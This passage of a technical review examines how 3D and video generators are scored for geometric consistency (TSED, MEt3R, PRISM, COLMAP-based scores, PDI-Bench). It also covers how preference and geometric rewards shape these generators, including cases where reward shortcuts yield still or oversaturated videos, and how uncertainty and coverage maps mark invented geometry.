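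Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the results from the full-access setting with the true objects and scored them from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The agents' scores were closer together on 3D plausibility, meaning a coherent shape without structural absurdities, than on fidelity to the target. Even the weaker agents could usually produce a believable object, but they did much worse at matching the target's proportions and details. The five-point scale may exaggerate this pattern if most agents scored near the top for plausibility. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the seven agents tested, but it gave its own reconstructions the second-lowest scores.

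The computed scores differed in a similar way. With full access, the best agent (Claude Opus 5) and the worst (MiniMax M3) scored 0.957 and 0.857 on image similarity, but their Chamfer distances were 0.002 and 0.014. These use squared distances, so the typical gap between surfaces was about 2.6 times as large for MiniMax M3.

More evidence about the target also improved Opus 5's geometry far more than its appearance. Between one image and full access, its image similarity rose from 0.910 to 0.957, while its Chamfer distance fell from 0.015 to 0.002. Going from one image to four lowered the Chamfer distance from 0.015 to 0.011 but raised the median error in the number of separate pieces, tunnels and enclosed cavities from 0.83 to 0.93. A handle fused to its mug, for example, changes the number of tunnels by closing the hole but barely changes the distance between surfaces.

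## Measuring consistency when the true scene is unknown

PSNR, the Chamfer distance and the F-score all need a record of the actual scene, which often doesn't exist for generated views. A system given three photographs of a room may produce a full circle of views around it, most of which nobody photographed. A video made from a text prompt shows a place that does not exist. Yu, Forghani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Long-Term Photometric Consistent Novel View Synthesis with Diffusion Models* that even with a held-out photograph, PSNR and LPIPS lose their meaning far from the input photograph, because there is no longer one correct picture. FID doesn't need a correct picture, but images that don't match the requested camera position can still score very well on it.

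A program can still check consistency, which only requires comparing the generated views with one another.

### Matched points and epipolar lines

The line along which stereo software searches for a point's match is called its epipolar line. Yu and colleagues use it to score generated views. A program finds distinctive patches in both views with SIFT, a classical feature detector, matches them, and measures how far each match falls from its line. For a point $p$ and its match $p'$, the symmetric epipolar distance is

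$$\text{SED} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(p', \ell') + d(p, \ell)\right],$$

where $\ell'$ is the line on which $p'$ should lie, $\ell$ is the line for $p$, and $d$ is a distance in pixels. The program computes the lines from the requested camera positions, so a good picture from the wrong position fails. The thresholded version, TSED, counts a pair of views as consistent if it has at least 10 matches and their median SED is below a chosen limit. A system's score is the share of neighbouring views that pass.

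TSED distinguished two systems that had almost the same FID. On house-tour videos, after 20 generated images, the FID was 41.87 for an earlier system called GeoGPT and 41.95 for the one by Yu and colleagues. GeoGPT's neighbouring views had only 33 matches on average, compared with 94 for Yu and colleagues' system, and fewer of its pairs passed.

SED ignores error along the epipolar line. Suppose two cameras stand side by side, half a metre apart, and point the same way, so all the epipolar lines are horizontal. A poster on a wall 4 m away should shift by 125 pixels between the views. If it shifts by 83 pixels, its SED is still zero, because that shift would be correct for a poster 6 m away. Each corner could even shift horizontally by a different amount, crumpling the poster, and SED would still be zero.

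*Learn Your Scales* (2025) tests whether generated views agree on scale by moving the camera along two different axes and comparing the resulting views with each other. One photograph does not determine a scene's scale, so a generator may place a wall 4 m away in one new view and 8 m away in another. Comparing either view with the photograph cannot reveal the mismatch, because both distances lie on the same ray from the original camera. Suppose a mark on the wall is at the centre of the photograph, and one new camera is half a metre to the right and the other half a metre higher. The mark appears 125 pixels left of centre in the first view, where the wall is at 4 m, and 62.5 pixels below centre in the second, where it is at 8 m. Each position is consistent with the photograph, but in both views the mark is 44 pixels from the epipolar line given by its position in the other view.

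### Networks that predict a 3D point for every pixel

SIFT finds few matches on plain surfaces, so many newer scores use networks that predict geometry directly. *DUSt3R* (Wang, Leroy and colleagues, 2023) introduced a network that predicts a 3D position for every pixel in two photographs, without any camera information. All the positions are relative to the first camera, so a program can calculate depth, matches and camera positions from them.

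Training compares the predicted points with the true ones, after dividing each set by its average distance so that scale doesn't matter. The network also outputs a confidence $C$ for each pixel. If $\ell$ is the pixel's position error, the pixel adds

$$C\,\ell - \alpha \log C$$

to the loss, where $\alpha$ is a constant. This is smallest at $C = \alpha/\ell$, so the network learns low confidence where it expects large errors. But the design keeps $C$ above 1, so a pixel's error always counts. Wang and colleagues note that this forces the network to extrapolate in difficult areas, such as those that only one photograph shows.

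DUSt3R's design does not force its points to obey camera geometry. The network has to learn this from its training data, which contain only geometrically consistent examples. DUSt3R returns a point for every pixel of any two images, whereas triangulation leaves a hole where it finds no match.

Its successors share this property. MASt3R adds features for matching pixels between images. *VGGT* (2025) processes up to hundreds of images together and returns cameras, depth maps, 3D points and point tracks in under a second. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) outputs only cameras and depth maps, but a depth map still has a value for every pixel.

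### MEt3R

Asim, Wewer and colleagues (2025), in *MEt3R*, use DUSt3R to compare two generated images. DUSt3R predicts the 3D points, and a second network, DINO, computes features for each small area of the images. The program attaches these features to the points and renders both sets of points from the first camera. Where the two renderings overlap, it measures how similar the features are and averages the result into a similarity $S$, which is at most 1. It then swaps the images and repeats the process:

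$$\text{MEt3R}(I_1, I_2) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S(I_1, I_2) + S(I_2, I_1)\right).$$

A MEt3R score of zero means perfect agreement. Comparing features instead of colours makes the score less sensitive to highlights and brightness changes, which also occur in real footage. The table compares MEt3R with a colour-based score, which warps one frame onto the next and computes PSNR. Both scores are averages over 100 house-tour sequences.

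| Source of the views | MEt3R (lower is better) | Warped colours, PSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GenWarp | 0.120 | 21.4 |
| PhotoNVS (the system by Yu and colleagues) | 0.069 | 25.1 |
| MV-LDM (the paper's own system) | 0.036 | 28.5 |
| DFM | 0.026 | 39.6 |
| Real video | 0.022 | 33.5 |

DFM builds a radiance field inside its diffusion model, which makes its views consistent but blurry. The colour score rates these blurry views as more consistent than real video, but MEt3R does not. Real video still scores above zero on MEt3R because the predicted points and features are imperfect.

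Asim and colleagues also show image pairs that pass TSED despite obvious changes, because enough matches elsewhere in the image can outweigh them. MEt3R compares every overlapping pixel. It needs no camera positions, so it works on ordinary generated videos but cannot detect that a view comes from the wrong position.

### PRISM

MEt3R has little to compare when two views barely overlap. Stern and colleagues designed PRISM for this case. They feed the source photograph, the camera movement and the generated view into a version of Zero-1-to-3 and extract its internal activations. A small added network condenses these into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. They trained this network on part of their set of repainted objects and kept the rest for testing. Training brings the embedding of the true view close to those of views with only the hidden parts repainted, and moves it away from those with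 the visible parts repainted or the wrong camera angle.

PRISM works without ground truth by comparing embeddings of a system's outputs with embeddings of real views of other objects. The distance between the two sets of embeddings was 0.69 for acceptable repaintings and 0.98 for unacceptable ones. FID barely separated the two groups, at 102 and 107, and PSNR against the true view was slightly better for the unacceptable ones.

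Stern and colleagues also asked 40 people to compare outputs from five systems. Across four questions, a version of PRISM that uses the true view had correlations of 0.21 to 0.39 with the participants' votes, compared with −0.03 to 0.18 for MEt3R. Even PRISM's correlations are modest, and the tests cover only single objects.

### Scores for scenes that cannot exist

In SysCON3D, Paul and colleagues tested whether such scores can recognise images that do not show one scene. They took sets of 3 to 21 photographs from nine real scenes and corrupted them in five ways:

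- replacing one photograph with one from another scene;
- replacing about 30% of the photographs;
- drawing every photograph at random from the nine scenes;
- covering parts of the photographs with patches of noise;
- using images of pure noise.

For each corruption, the table gives the number of set sizes, out of seven, at which a score correctly rated the corrupted sets as less consistent, on average, than photographs of one scene.

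| Score | One foreign photograph | About 30% foreign | Random mixture | Noise patches | Pure noise | Total of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEt3R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 8 (23%) |
| Best learned variant | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 25 (71%) |
| PRISM | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 22 (63%) |
| SED | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 17 (49%) |
| TSED | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 19 (54%) |

MEt3R did worse than the roughly 50% accuracy expected by chance. At every set size, it scored random mixtures of places as more consistent than a real scene.

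The best learned variant takes its geometry from MASt3R and replaces the mean disagreement with a distance between the whole distribution of disagreements and the ideal of all zeros. If $e$ and $e'$ are two disagreements drawn at random, this distance is

$$E\,k(e,e') - 2\,E\,k(e,0) + k(0,0), \qquad k(a,b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(a-b)^2}}.$$

Paul and colleagues credit the improvement to this change. But when the disagreements are well below 1, the formula gives roughly the square of their mean. The published scores fit this approximation. With three input photographs, SEVA's outputs scored 0.259 on MEt3R and 0.065 on the new variant, close to 0.259 squared, which is 0.067. Squaring cannot change which of two sets scores worse, so the improvement must come from larger disagreements, where the approximation fails, or from some other difference between the two programs.

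Both of these scores, and nearly all the other variants built on learned geometry, rated pure noise as more consistent than a real scene. The networks return dense 3D points even for noise, and different patches of noise have very similar features, so the measured disagreement is small. VGGT produced much the same canopy shape from different noise images, which suggests that the shape came from its training and not from the input. TSED rejects every pair of noise images because SIFT finds no distinctive points in them.

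The random mixtures show the error in the geometry itself. About 89% of their image pairs combined two different places and should have had no overlap. DUSt3R's output had zero overlap for only 26% of pairs, compared with 41% for Fast3R (another network of this type), 68% for MASt3R and 71% for VGGT.

The networks' confidence is only sometimes useful. From real scenes to noise, it fell from 3.38 to 1.01 for MASt3R and from 2.12 to 1.00, the lowest possible value, for VGGT, but it rose from 2.61 to 2.91 for DUSt3R.

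These corruptions are deliberately crude, but the same failure occurs in real outputs. Paul and colleagues show two neighbouring frames, generated by MVSplat360, that share no visible content. MASt3R and VGGT still matched many pixels between them, and these matches would merge the frames into one scene.

They also found that MEt3R gives a better score to copies of a single photograph than to a real set. This is harder to call a mistake, because identical pictures agree with one another, even though they provide no evidence about depth.

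### COLMAP as a verifier

Some failures of COLMAP, the classical reconstruction program, can be used to score consistency. COLMAP matches SIFT features, discards matches that do not fit a single camera geometry, and leaves out any image with too few matches remaining. It then computes dense depth maps for the images it kept, which are called registered images.

Paul and colleagues turn these outcomes into a score. For each image with a usable depth map, they multiply the share of pixels with a valid depth by how well two of COLMAP's depth estimates agree at those pixels. They average this over the images and multiply the average by the share of a full circle that the registered cameras cover. If the average is 0.5 and the cameras cover 90°, the score is $0.5 \times 90/360 = 0.125$.

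The same checks would be weaker evidence if they used matches from a learned network such as DUSt3R or VGGT. These networks predict the points, cameras and matches together, so the three could agree with one another even if the scene is invented.

To see which scores agree with human judgment, Paul and colleagues had eight systems turn three, six or nine photographs of a scene into a video that circles it. Eleven participants, two of them experts, made 959 pairwise comparisons. In each, they saw the input photographs and chose the better video for 3D consistency, realism and plausibility. A chess-style rating method turned the votes into a ranking of the systems. The table shows each score's rank correlation with the human ranking on 24 DL3DV scenes, where 1 means the same order.

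| Score | 3 photographs | 6 photographs | 9 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEt3R | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| PRISM | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Best learned variant | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| COLMAP-based score | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

A correlation of 0.98 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of the last two systems. These correlations are rough because there are just eight systems, and a random order would reach 0.24 more than a quarter of the time. The human ranking also doesn't measure only consistency, because realism and plausibility together make up half the weight.

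Most of the COLMAP-based score's agreement with people comes from how much of the circle it covers. With nine photographs, coverage alone had a correlation of 0.93 with people's judgments, while the score without coverage had 0.50. DepthSplat and Long-LRM, which people ranked first and second, predict one set of splats and render every frame from it. COLMAP registered 50% and 29% of their frames, respectively, and at most 14% of any other system's.

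The score's absolute value means little. Sets of 21 real photographs of one scene scored 0.012 on average, lower than any of the eight systems scored when given nine photographs. Replacing one of the 21 with a photograph of another place lowered the average only to 0.011. The score is therefore most useful for comparing systems that generate views from the same cameras.

COLMAP also fails on blank, reflective or repetitive surfaces and on images with little overlap, so an accurate video of a white corridor could score close to zero. In the study, about 1% of runs failed, and repeating them with stronger matching methods made no significant difference, so Paul and colleagues attribute these failures to the generated images. They recommend inspecting the images when COLMAP and a learned score disagree by a large amount.

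### Objects that change size

The scores described so far assume a static scene. *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (Wu, Pi and colleagues, 2026) presents PDI-Bench, which tests moving objects in generated videos. Learned programs outline an object, track points on it, and estimate its depth and the camera's movement. PDI-Bench then combines three errors into one index.

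The scale error uses the pinhole formula, under which $h \times Z$ should stay constant for an object of fixed size, where $h$ is its height in pixels and $Z$ is its distance in metres. A lorry that is 100 pixels tall at 10 m should be 50 pixels tall at 20 m. If it is 60 pixels tall, the error is $\ln(60 \times 20) - \ln(100 \times 10) \approx 0.18$. The motion error penalises sudden changes of speed or direction, and the rigidity error measures whether distances between points on the object change unevenly. The index weights the scale and motion errors at 0.4 each and the rigidity error at 0.2. Lower is better for the index and all three errors.

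| Source of the video | Index | Scale | Motion | Rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| CogVideoX-3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Sora | 0.83 | 1.68 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.88 | 1.85 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Motion is almost as smooth in the generated videos as in real ones, but the objects' sizes drift. The same thing happened when Wu and colleagues extended another model's videos from the 81 frames it was trained on to 129, with a motion error of 0.32 and a scale error of 2.86. They argue that common perceptual scores miss such faults because these scores compare image statistics or general content, but their main comparison doesn't include a perceptual score for the same clips.

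The order of the weaker systems is uncertain because each made only 28 clips, and a few bad ones dominate its average. The 95% interval for Sora's index, for example, runs from 0.27 to 1.48. HunyuanVideo was the best generator for objects moving towards or away from the camera and the worst for objects that pass behind something, where its scale error was 5.38, a factor of about 200. A size change that large is hard to imagine in an otherwise realistic-looking video, so some of the error may come from the measuring programs losing track of the object.

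Seven computer-vision experts rated 105 of the clips and ranked the systems in the same order as the index. But the top two generators' average ratings were 2.96 and 2.97 on a ten-point scale, so the match is partly luck. The index also depends on learned depth estimates, and its geometry assumes rigid objects, although one of its five categories is moving people and animals.

### A consistent invention passes

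Suppose the room has an alcove behind the cupboard, and a system generates views that all show a flat, patterned wall there, 4 m from the original cameras. Every match lies on its epipolar line, so the pairs pass TSED. The features that MEt3R compares agree, and COLMAP reconstructs the false wall as a dense surface. In PRISM's training examples, plausible repainting of hidden parts counts as acceptable. The false wall might outscore accurate views of the alcove, because the alcove's sides come in and out of view as the camera moves, leaving fewer points to match. PDI-Bench has the same limit, since a lorry at half its proper size passes if it is half-size at every distance.

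The gap between consistency scores and geometric fidelity is partly deliberate. Asim and colleagues require that a consistency score not penalise consistent views for differing from the ground truth. That is reasonable when many answers are acceptable, but it means that a good score is no evidence of geometric fidelity.

Including the input photographs among the scored images could expose contradicting content, such as a misplaced cupboard, but not the false wall.

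A system that renders every view from one scene model produces consistent views even if the model is wrong. Fitting a model to generated views can therefore improve a consistency score without moving any surface closer to its true position. A generator trained with such a score as its reward can get a perfect score by producing a flat wall, whatever the true scene looks like.

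## Training with human preferences and geometric rewards

Some researchers train generators on consistency scores, and others on people's choices between outputs. Both groups usually use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method first developed for language models. DPO needs only a better and a worse output for the same input, not a correct answer.

### How a comparison changes the model

The program runs the generator several times on one input, with different starting noise each time. A person or a scoring program then picks a better output $x^w$ and a worse one $x^l$. Training makes the better output more probable and the worse one less probable, compared with a frozen copy of the original model:

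$$\mathcal{L} = -E\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho(x^w) - \rho(x^l))\big)\right], \qquad \rho(x) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}.$$

Here $c$ is the input, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A diffusion model does not give these probabilities directly, so the loss replaces them with a measure of how much better the model in training removes noise from each output than the frozen copy does.

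Suppose the original model returns a flat wall behind the cupboard 60% of the time and an alcove 40% of the time, and raters prefer the flat wall in two out of three comparisons. With unlimited comparisons, perfect training and $\beta = 1$, minimizing the loss doubles the odds of a flat wall, from 60:40 to 75:25. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds quadruple to about 86:14. The comparisons change how often the model gives each answer, but they add no evidence about what is behind the cupboard in any particular room.

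### SAM 3D and people's choices

Meta's SAM 3D generates an object's 3D shape from one photograph. Most people cannot model a 3D shape, but they can choose which of several shapes best matches a photograph, so Chen and colleagues collected their data through such choices. An annotator compares about eight candidates, two at a time, and can rotate and zoom each one. After each comparison, the next candidate replaces the rejected one, and the annotator rates the final winner against a quality standard. A shape that passes becomes an ordinary training example, and the rejected shapes are used as the worse examples in DPO pairs. Annotators made more than seven million pairwise choices.

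Annotators can see every side of the candidates, but the photograph shows them only one side of the real object. If two cupboards match the photograph equally well and one has no back, they will probably choose the one with a back. That is the right choice for most cupboards, but not if the real object is a shop display that is hollow at the back.

Chen and colleagues added the preference stages because people notice properties such as symmetry and closure (a surface without holes), which a general objective like flow matching captures poorly. The table shows the model's scores on the artist-made reference shapes at successive points in training. F1 is the F-score at a threshold of 0.01, and volume overlap is the volume two shapes share divided by the volume they fill together.

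| Training added at each stage | F1 | Volume overlap | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic objects on their own | 0.1349 | 0.1202 | 0.1036 |
| Synthetic objects pasted into photographs | 0.1705 | 0.1683 | 0.0760 |
| Shapes that annotators chose | 0.2027 | 0.2025 | 0.0578 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 0.2156 | 0.2156 | 0.0498 |
| Shapes that artists modelled | 0.2331 | 0.2337 | 0.0445 |
| Preferences again (DPO) | 0.2344 | 0.2311 | 0.0400 |

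The first preference stage improved all three scores. The second barely changed F1 and slightly lowered volume overlap, but it cut the Chamfer distance by 10%. This would make sense if preference training mostly removes gross faults, because a stray fragment far from the object adds a lot to an average distance but barely changes F1. Together, the two preference stages account for about a fifth of the total fall in Chamfer distance.

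Preference and measured accuracy mostly rose together here, partly because Chen and colleagues wanted the shape that best matches the photograph, not the most attractive one, and the photograph is real evidence of the visible side. Holes and floating fragments also look bad and are wrong for nearly every object. For the hidden side, the artists who made the reference shapes relied on symmetry and common sense, and the annotators probably did too. Agreement there shows that both groups expect the same kind of back.

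Favouring typical answers also lowers the average error, as strong guidance does, at the cost of more mistakes on unusual objects.

In tests on photographs of real objects, people preferred SAM 3D to competing systems by at least 5 to 1. The raters again chose the shape that most accurately matched the photograph, so the win rate shows that training achieved its aim but provides little evidence about hidden sides. It also reflects the whole system, not just the preference stages. The labels are noisy even for visible shape. Two annotators agreed on fewer than 75% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to candidates that were very similar or had different faults. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) similarly notes that, for systems that turn text into 3D objects, preferences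 based on rendered images "do not certify geometry".

### FixAnything and recovered camera positions

After ordinary training, FixAnything, a rendering-repair system by Vuong and colleagues, still invented structures that shifted between frames. The researchers then used a program to choose among its videos. For each of 1,000 new scenes, they generated five videos and ran COLMAP on each to recover the camera positions, which they already knew from the original footage.

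The pose score measures how close the recovered positions are to the known ones. For each pair of frames, an exact match scores 1, an error of 1° scores 0.8, and an error of 5° or more scores 0. Vuong and colleagues trained only on pairs of videos whose average scores differed by at least 0.2.

The pose score rose from 61.12% to 68.32%, while the image scores improved only modestly. In the video with the drifting tree-like shape, the retrained model left out the shape, which was both inconsistent and absent from the real scene, and its output came close to the real footage.

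This reward includes a real measurement, the camera path, so a consistent video from the wrong path scores badly. But it does not measure the surfaces, so a false flat wall behind the cupboard can still score well. Vuong and colleagues count invented content as a failure only when it contradicts the photographs, so they would not count this wall. The modest rise in the image scores is better evidence about accuracy than the rise in the pose score, because the image scores compare the output with real photographs and the pose score was the training target.

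### Epipolar and reprojection errors

A video generated from a text prompt has no known camera path to compare it with, so Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues (2025), in *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models*, estimate the epipolar lines from the video itself. Their method, Epipolar-DPO, generates three videos per prompt and matches SIFT features between frames. It then finds the camera geometry that fits most of the matches and measures how far the matches fall from their epipolar lines. In each training pair, the preferred video is the one with the smaller average distance, known as the Sampson error. The training uses only static scenes, because a person walking past would count as an error.

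On 400 test videos, the Sampson error fell from 0.190 to 0.131, and the share of videos that people rated as consistent rose from 54.1% to 71.8%. Kupyn and colleagues also fitted splats to 80% of each video's frames and compared renderings with the other 20%. PSNR rose from 22.32 to 23.13 dB, which corresponds to about 17% less squared error. This gain is useful for building a scene model from a generated video, but PSNR here measures how well the video's frames agree with each other, not whether they match a real place.

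Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *VideoGPA* that such checks use only scattered matches, so a video with frozen regions or collapsed textures can pass. Their reward covers the whole image. VGGT estimates depth and camera positions for ten frames, and a program merges the frames into one coloured point cloud, projects the cloud back into each frame and measures how much the result differs from the original. About 2,500 pairs were enough for training.

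When Du and colleagues retrained a model that turns an image into a video, the results were mixed:

- The epipolar error fell from 0.585 to 0.539.
- The reprojection error, the kind of error that training was supposed to reduce, barely changed, from 0.485 to 0.483.
- The PSNR of the reprojected frames fell from 22.85 to 21.24 dB.
- A network that imitates human ratings preferred the new videos to the original model's in 76% of comparisons.
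- In a study with 25 people, VideoGPA received 53.5% of the votes among four methods, and Epipolar-DPO received 22.4%.

Sharpness may explain part of this. A standard measure of it rose from 300 to 839, which may be partly why people preferred the videos, and fine detail is harder to reproduce from a point cloud. A version that Du and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps instead of 10,000 had better geometry on the same test, with a reprojection error of 0.445 and an epipolar error of 0.509, but it won only 66% of comparisons. In another of their tests, on 150 videos, the longer training gave slightly better geometry, so the effect of training length is unclear.

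Du and colleagues measured these reprojection errors with Depth Anything 3 instead of VGGT because the model had been trained on VGGT's scores. But the two networks had ranked the videos identically in every one of more than 3,000 groups, so this check is hardly independent. Paul and colleagues found that VGGT also matches pixels between images that have nothing in common.

Kupyn and colleagues compared learned and classical rewards. Training on MEt3R's score gave a Sampson error of 0.176, compared with 0.131 for training on SIFT matches, although both models reached the same MEt3R score of 0.049. The SIFT-trained model had an advantage on Sampson error because that was its reward. The gap was much smaller when the learned reward was VGGT reprojection, which gave a Sampson error of 0.105, compared with 0.098 for SIFT matches, on a smaller set of videos. Learned rewards are therefore not always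 much worse than classical ones.

### Still videos and other shortcuts

A video that repeats one frame is perfectly consistent, so a consistency reward can teach a model to move less. Kupyn and colleagues remove nearly still videos from the training pairs and add a penalty for too little change over time. The table shows the effect of the penalty's weight. Dynamic degree measures how much motion the videos contain.

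| Training | Dynamic degree | Sampson error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.751 | 0.190 |
| DPO, no penalty | 0.627 | 0.127 |
| DPO, penalty weight 0.001 | 0.710 | 0.131 |
| DPO, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.860 | 0.192 |

A small penalty restored about two thirds of the lost movement while barely reducing consistency, but a large one eliminated the whole improvement.

In *WorldAlign*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) retrained two other video generators with both methods. The scenes contain people, animals and vehicles, which they exclude when measuring epipolar error.

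| Method | Wan2.2: epipolar error | Wan2.2: dynamic degree | Wan2.1: epipolar error | Wan2.1: dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.463 | 0.63 | 0.469 | 0.62 |
| Epipolar-DPO | 0.268 | 0.31 | 0.215 | 0.33 |
| VideoGPA | 0.308 | 0.54 | 0.243 | 0.42 |
| WorldAlign | 0.321 | 0.72 | 0.264 | 0.74 |

He and colleagues attribute most of the apparent gain from Epipolar-DPO and VideoGPA to reduced motion. Their comparison puts both methods at a disadvantage, because the rewards assume static scenes and the methods were trained on moving subjects. He and colleagues also write that Epipolar-DPO has no safeguard against still videos, but Kupyn and colleagues describe two, so the retrained version may have lacked them. By contrast, Du and colleagues report slightly more motion after training with VideoGPA, but they removed static videos before the evaluation, which could hide an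 increase in such videos.

WorldAlign addresses this by masking out moving subjects before measuring reprojection error and adding a reward for camera movement. With the masked reward alone, Wan2.2's dynamic degree fell from 0.63 to 0.42. Adding the camera reward raised it to 0.70, while the epipolar error rose only from 0.289 to 0.317. *ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026) trains a panoramic video generator on a different consistency reward and guards against still videos by also comparing each output with one from the model before this training.

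Models can exploit a reward in other ways. When Kupyn and colleagues replaced SIFT with SEA-RAFT, a learned matching network, the reward favoured oversaturated scenes. They also tried a training method that does not use a frozen copy of the original model. It reached a Sampson error of 0.068, about half that of Epipolar-DPO in the same test, but the videos had strong artifacts.

### Loss of variety

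Preference training can also make repeated outputs more alike. The evidence comes mainly from image generators trained with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of one such technique, explains that networks trained to predict human preferences favour certain styles, compositions and colours, and that repeated optimisation pushes outputs towards them. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a marked drop in diversity in two methods that had reached very high preference scores.

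For 3D scenes, this loss of diversity would affect more than style. The spread between runs would become a less reliable measure of uncertainty, as it does under strong guidance. If preference training moved the room model from 60:40 to 86:14 in favor of a flat wall, five runs would all show a flat wall 46% of the time instead of 8%.

### What these rewards can teach

A consistency reward can improve geometric fidelity by removing outputs that cannot be right. Suppose 20% of a model's videos show a flat wall in some frames and an alcove in others, 48% show a flat wall throughout, and 32% show an alcove throughout. If the real wall is flat in 60% of such scenes, the model is right about 42% of the time. If training removed every inconsistent video, 60% of the outputs would show a flat wall and 40% an alcove, and the model would be right 52% of the time. A consistency reward can't raise accuracy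 further, because both remaining kinds of video pass, and it may favour the flat wall, which is easier to match across frames.

A reward could instead compare each output with footage of the real room, which exists for many training scenes. Videos with flat walls would then win 60% of their comparisons with videos that show an alcove. With $\beta = 1$, the model's odds of generating flat walls rather than an alcove would move from 60:40 to about 69:31. Its output would match the real room 54% of the time, and it would miss more of the alcoves than before.

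## Marking invented geometry, and the uses that depend on it

Users cannot tell from any training reward which surfaces of a finished scene model came from photographs, so a program has to record this separately. Two systems already do part of this. HAD's scorer flags doubtful pixels during refitting, and SCENEANYTHING colours objects with inferred parts orange.

### Counting the photographs that show a surface

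A coverage map marks how well the photographs cover each surface. Chu, Pan and Shi (2026), in *View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting*, calculate coverage from the weights that splatting already uses. When a program renders the model from the camera of photograph $t$, splat $i$ contributes a weight $w_{tpi}$ to pixel $p$. If $\mathbf{d}_{ti}$ is the direction from the splat to that camera, then

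$$E_i = \sum_{t,p} w_{tpi}, \qquad \mathbf{D}_i = \sum_t \Big(\sum_p w_{tpi}\Big)\,\mathbf{d}_{ti}, \qquad \text{spread}_i = 1 - \frac{\lVert \mathbf{D}_i\rVert}{E_i}.$$

$E_i$ is the splat's exposure. The spread is 0 if every view of the splat comes from one direction, and it rises towards 1 as the views surround it.

In the room with the cupboard, splats on a generated wall behind the cupboard have zero exposure. The bands on either side, which only one camera sees, have some exposure but no spread. The wall that both cameras see has a spread of only 0.002 because the two viewing directions are about 7° apart, whereas cameras at right angles would give 0.29. Two photographs are enough for triangulation but can give a spread close to zero, so a map for a scene with few photographs should also show the number of photographs that cover each splat.

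Each splat stores these numbers, so a program can render them from any position, as it does colour. Chu and colleagues add seven such numbers per splat, which takes three extra rendering passes, and still reach 216 to 280 frames per second on one graphics card. A viewer could therefore show coverage with little slowdown.

The map is correct only if the program counts photographs and leaves out generated views, which would give the false wall plenty of exposure. The map also depends on the fitted geometry. If the fitted cupboard blocks only 90% of the light, splats on the wall behind it receive a tenth of the weight of every pixel they cover, and the wall counts as partly seen.

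*PRIMU* (2025) stores each splat's visibility in the photographs and its share of the rendering error there. Chen, Burgdorfer and Mordohai (2026) note in *VCURF* that choosing the next photograph by coverage alone beat choosing it by estimated uncertainty in *PRIMU*. They explain that a view with high estimated uncertainty can still add little to what the existing photographs show.

### How far a surface could move unnoticed

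Coverage does not show whether the photographs fix a surface's position. Both cameras see a blank wall, but moving it back changes neither picture.

Bayes' Rays, a 2024 method for radiance fields, measures this freedom by calculating how far each part of the scene could move without worsening the renderings' fit to the photographs. Near the fitted scene, a move of $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 h\delta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature of the loss. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the posterior, the uncertainty in position is about $1/\sqrt{h}$. Moving a textured wall from 4 m to 4.1 m changes its shift between the two photographs by 3 pixels, so $h$ is large. For a blank or hidden wall, $h$ is close to zero and the uncertainty is large.

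This is an approximation for small shifts. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may hold only over a limited range, and the alternative to the flat wall is 2 m away. Fitting to generated views also makes it less reliable, because a false wall that is moved no longer matches those views, which raises $h$.

*Predictive Photometric Uncertainty in Gaussian Splatting for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) explains that Bayes' Rays does not carry over easily to splats because it depends on a neural representation of the volume. Several later methods work with splats directly. FisherRF estimates how sensitive the renderings are to each splat's parameters. *Rendering-Aware Bayesian 3D Gaussian Splatting with Native Uncertainty and Adaptive Complexity Control* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a probability distribution over the splats' positions and shapes, draws several versions of the geometry from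 it and compares their renderings.

VCURF needs only rendered colour and depth, so it works with either kind of scene model. It places virtual cameras at random around the requested view, projects their renderings into that view, and adds up the differences in colour and depth. A pixel with fewer than two valid comparisons gets the maximum uncertainty. This detects fog and floating fragments, which look different from each position, but would miss a solid false wall that renders consistently from all of them.

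*QuantileGS* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several uncertainty maps with the colour errors in withheld photographs. The table gives the correlation between each map and the errors on three datasets. Variational-3DGS and Manifold compare sampled versions of a scene model, while PRIMU and QuantileGS learn from errors on photographs.

| Method | LLFF | Mip-NeRF 360 | LF |
|---|---|---|---|
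| FisherRF | −0.059 | −0.050 | −0.070 |
| Manifold | 0.186 | 0.221 | 0.173 |
| Variational-3DGS | 0.269 | 0.143 | 0.351 |
| PRIMU | 0.364 | 0.214 | 0.353 |
| QuantileGS | 0.421 | 0.368 | 0.393 |

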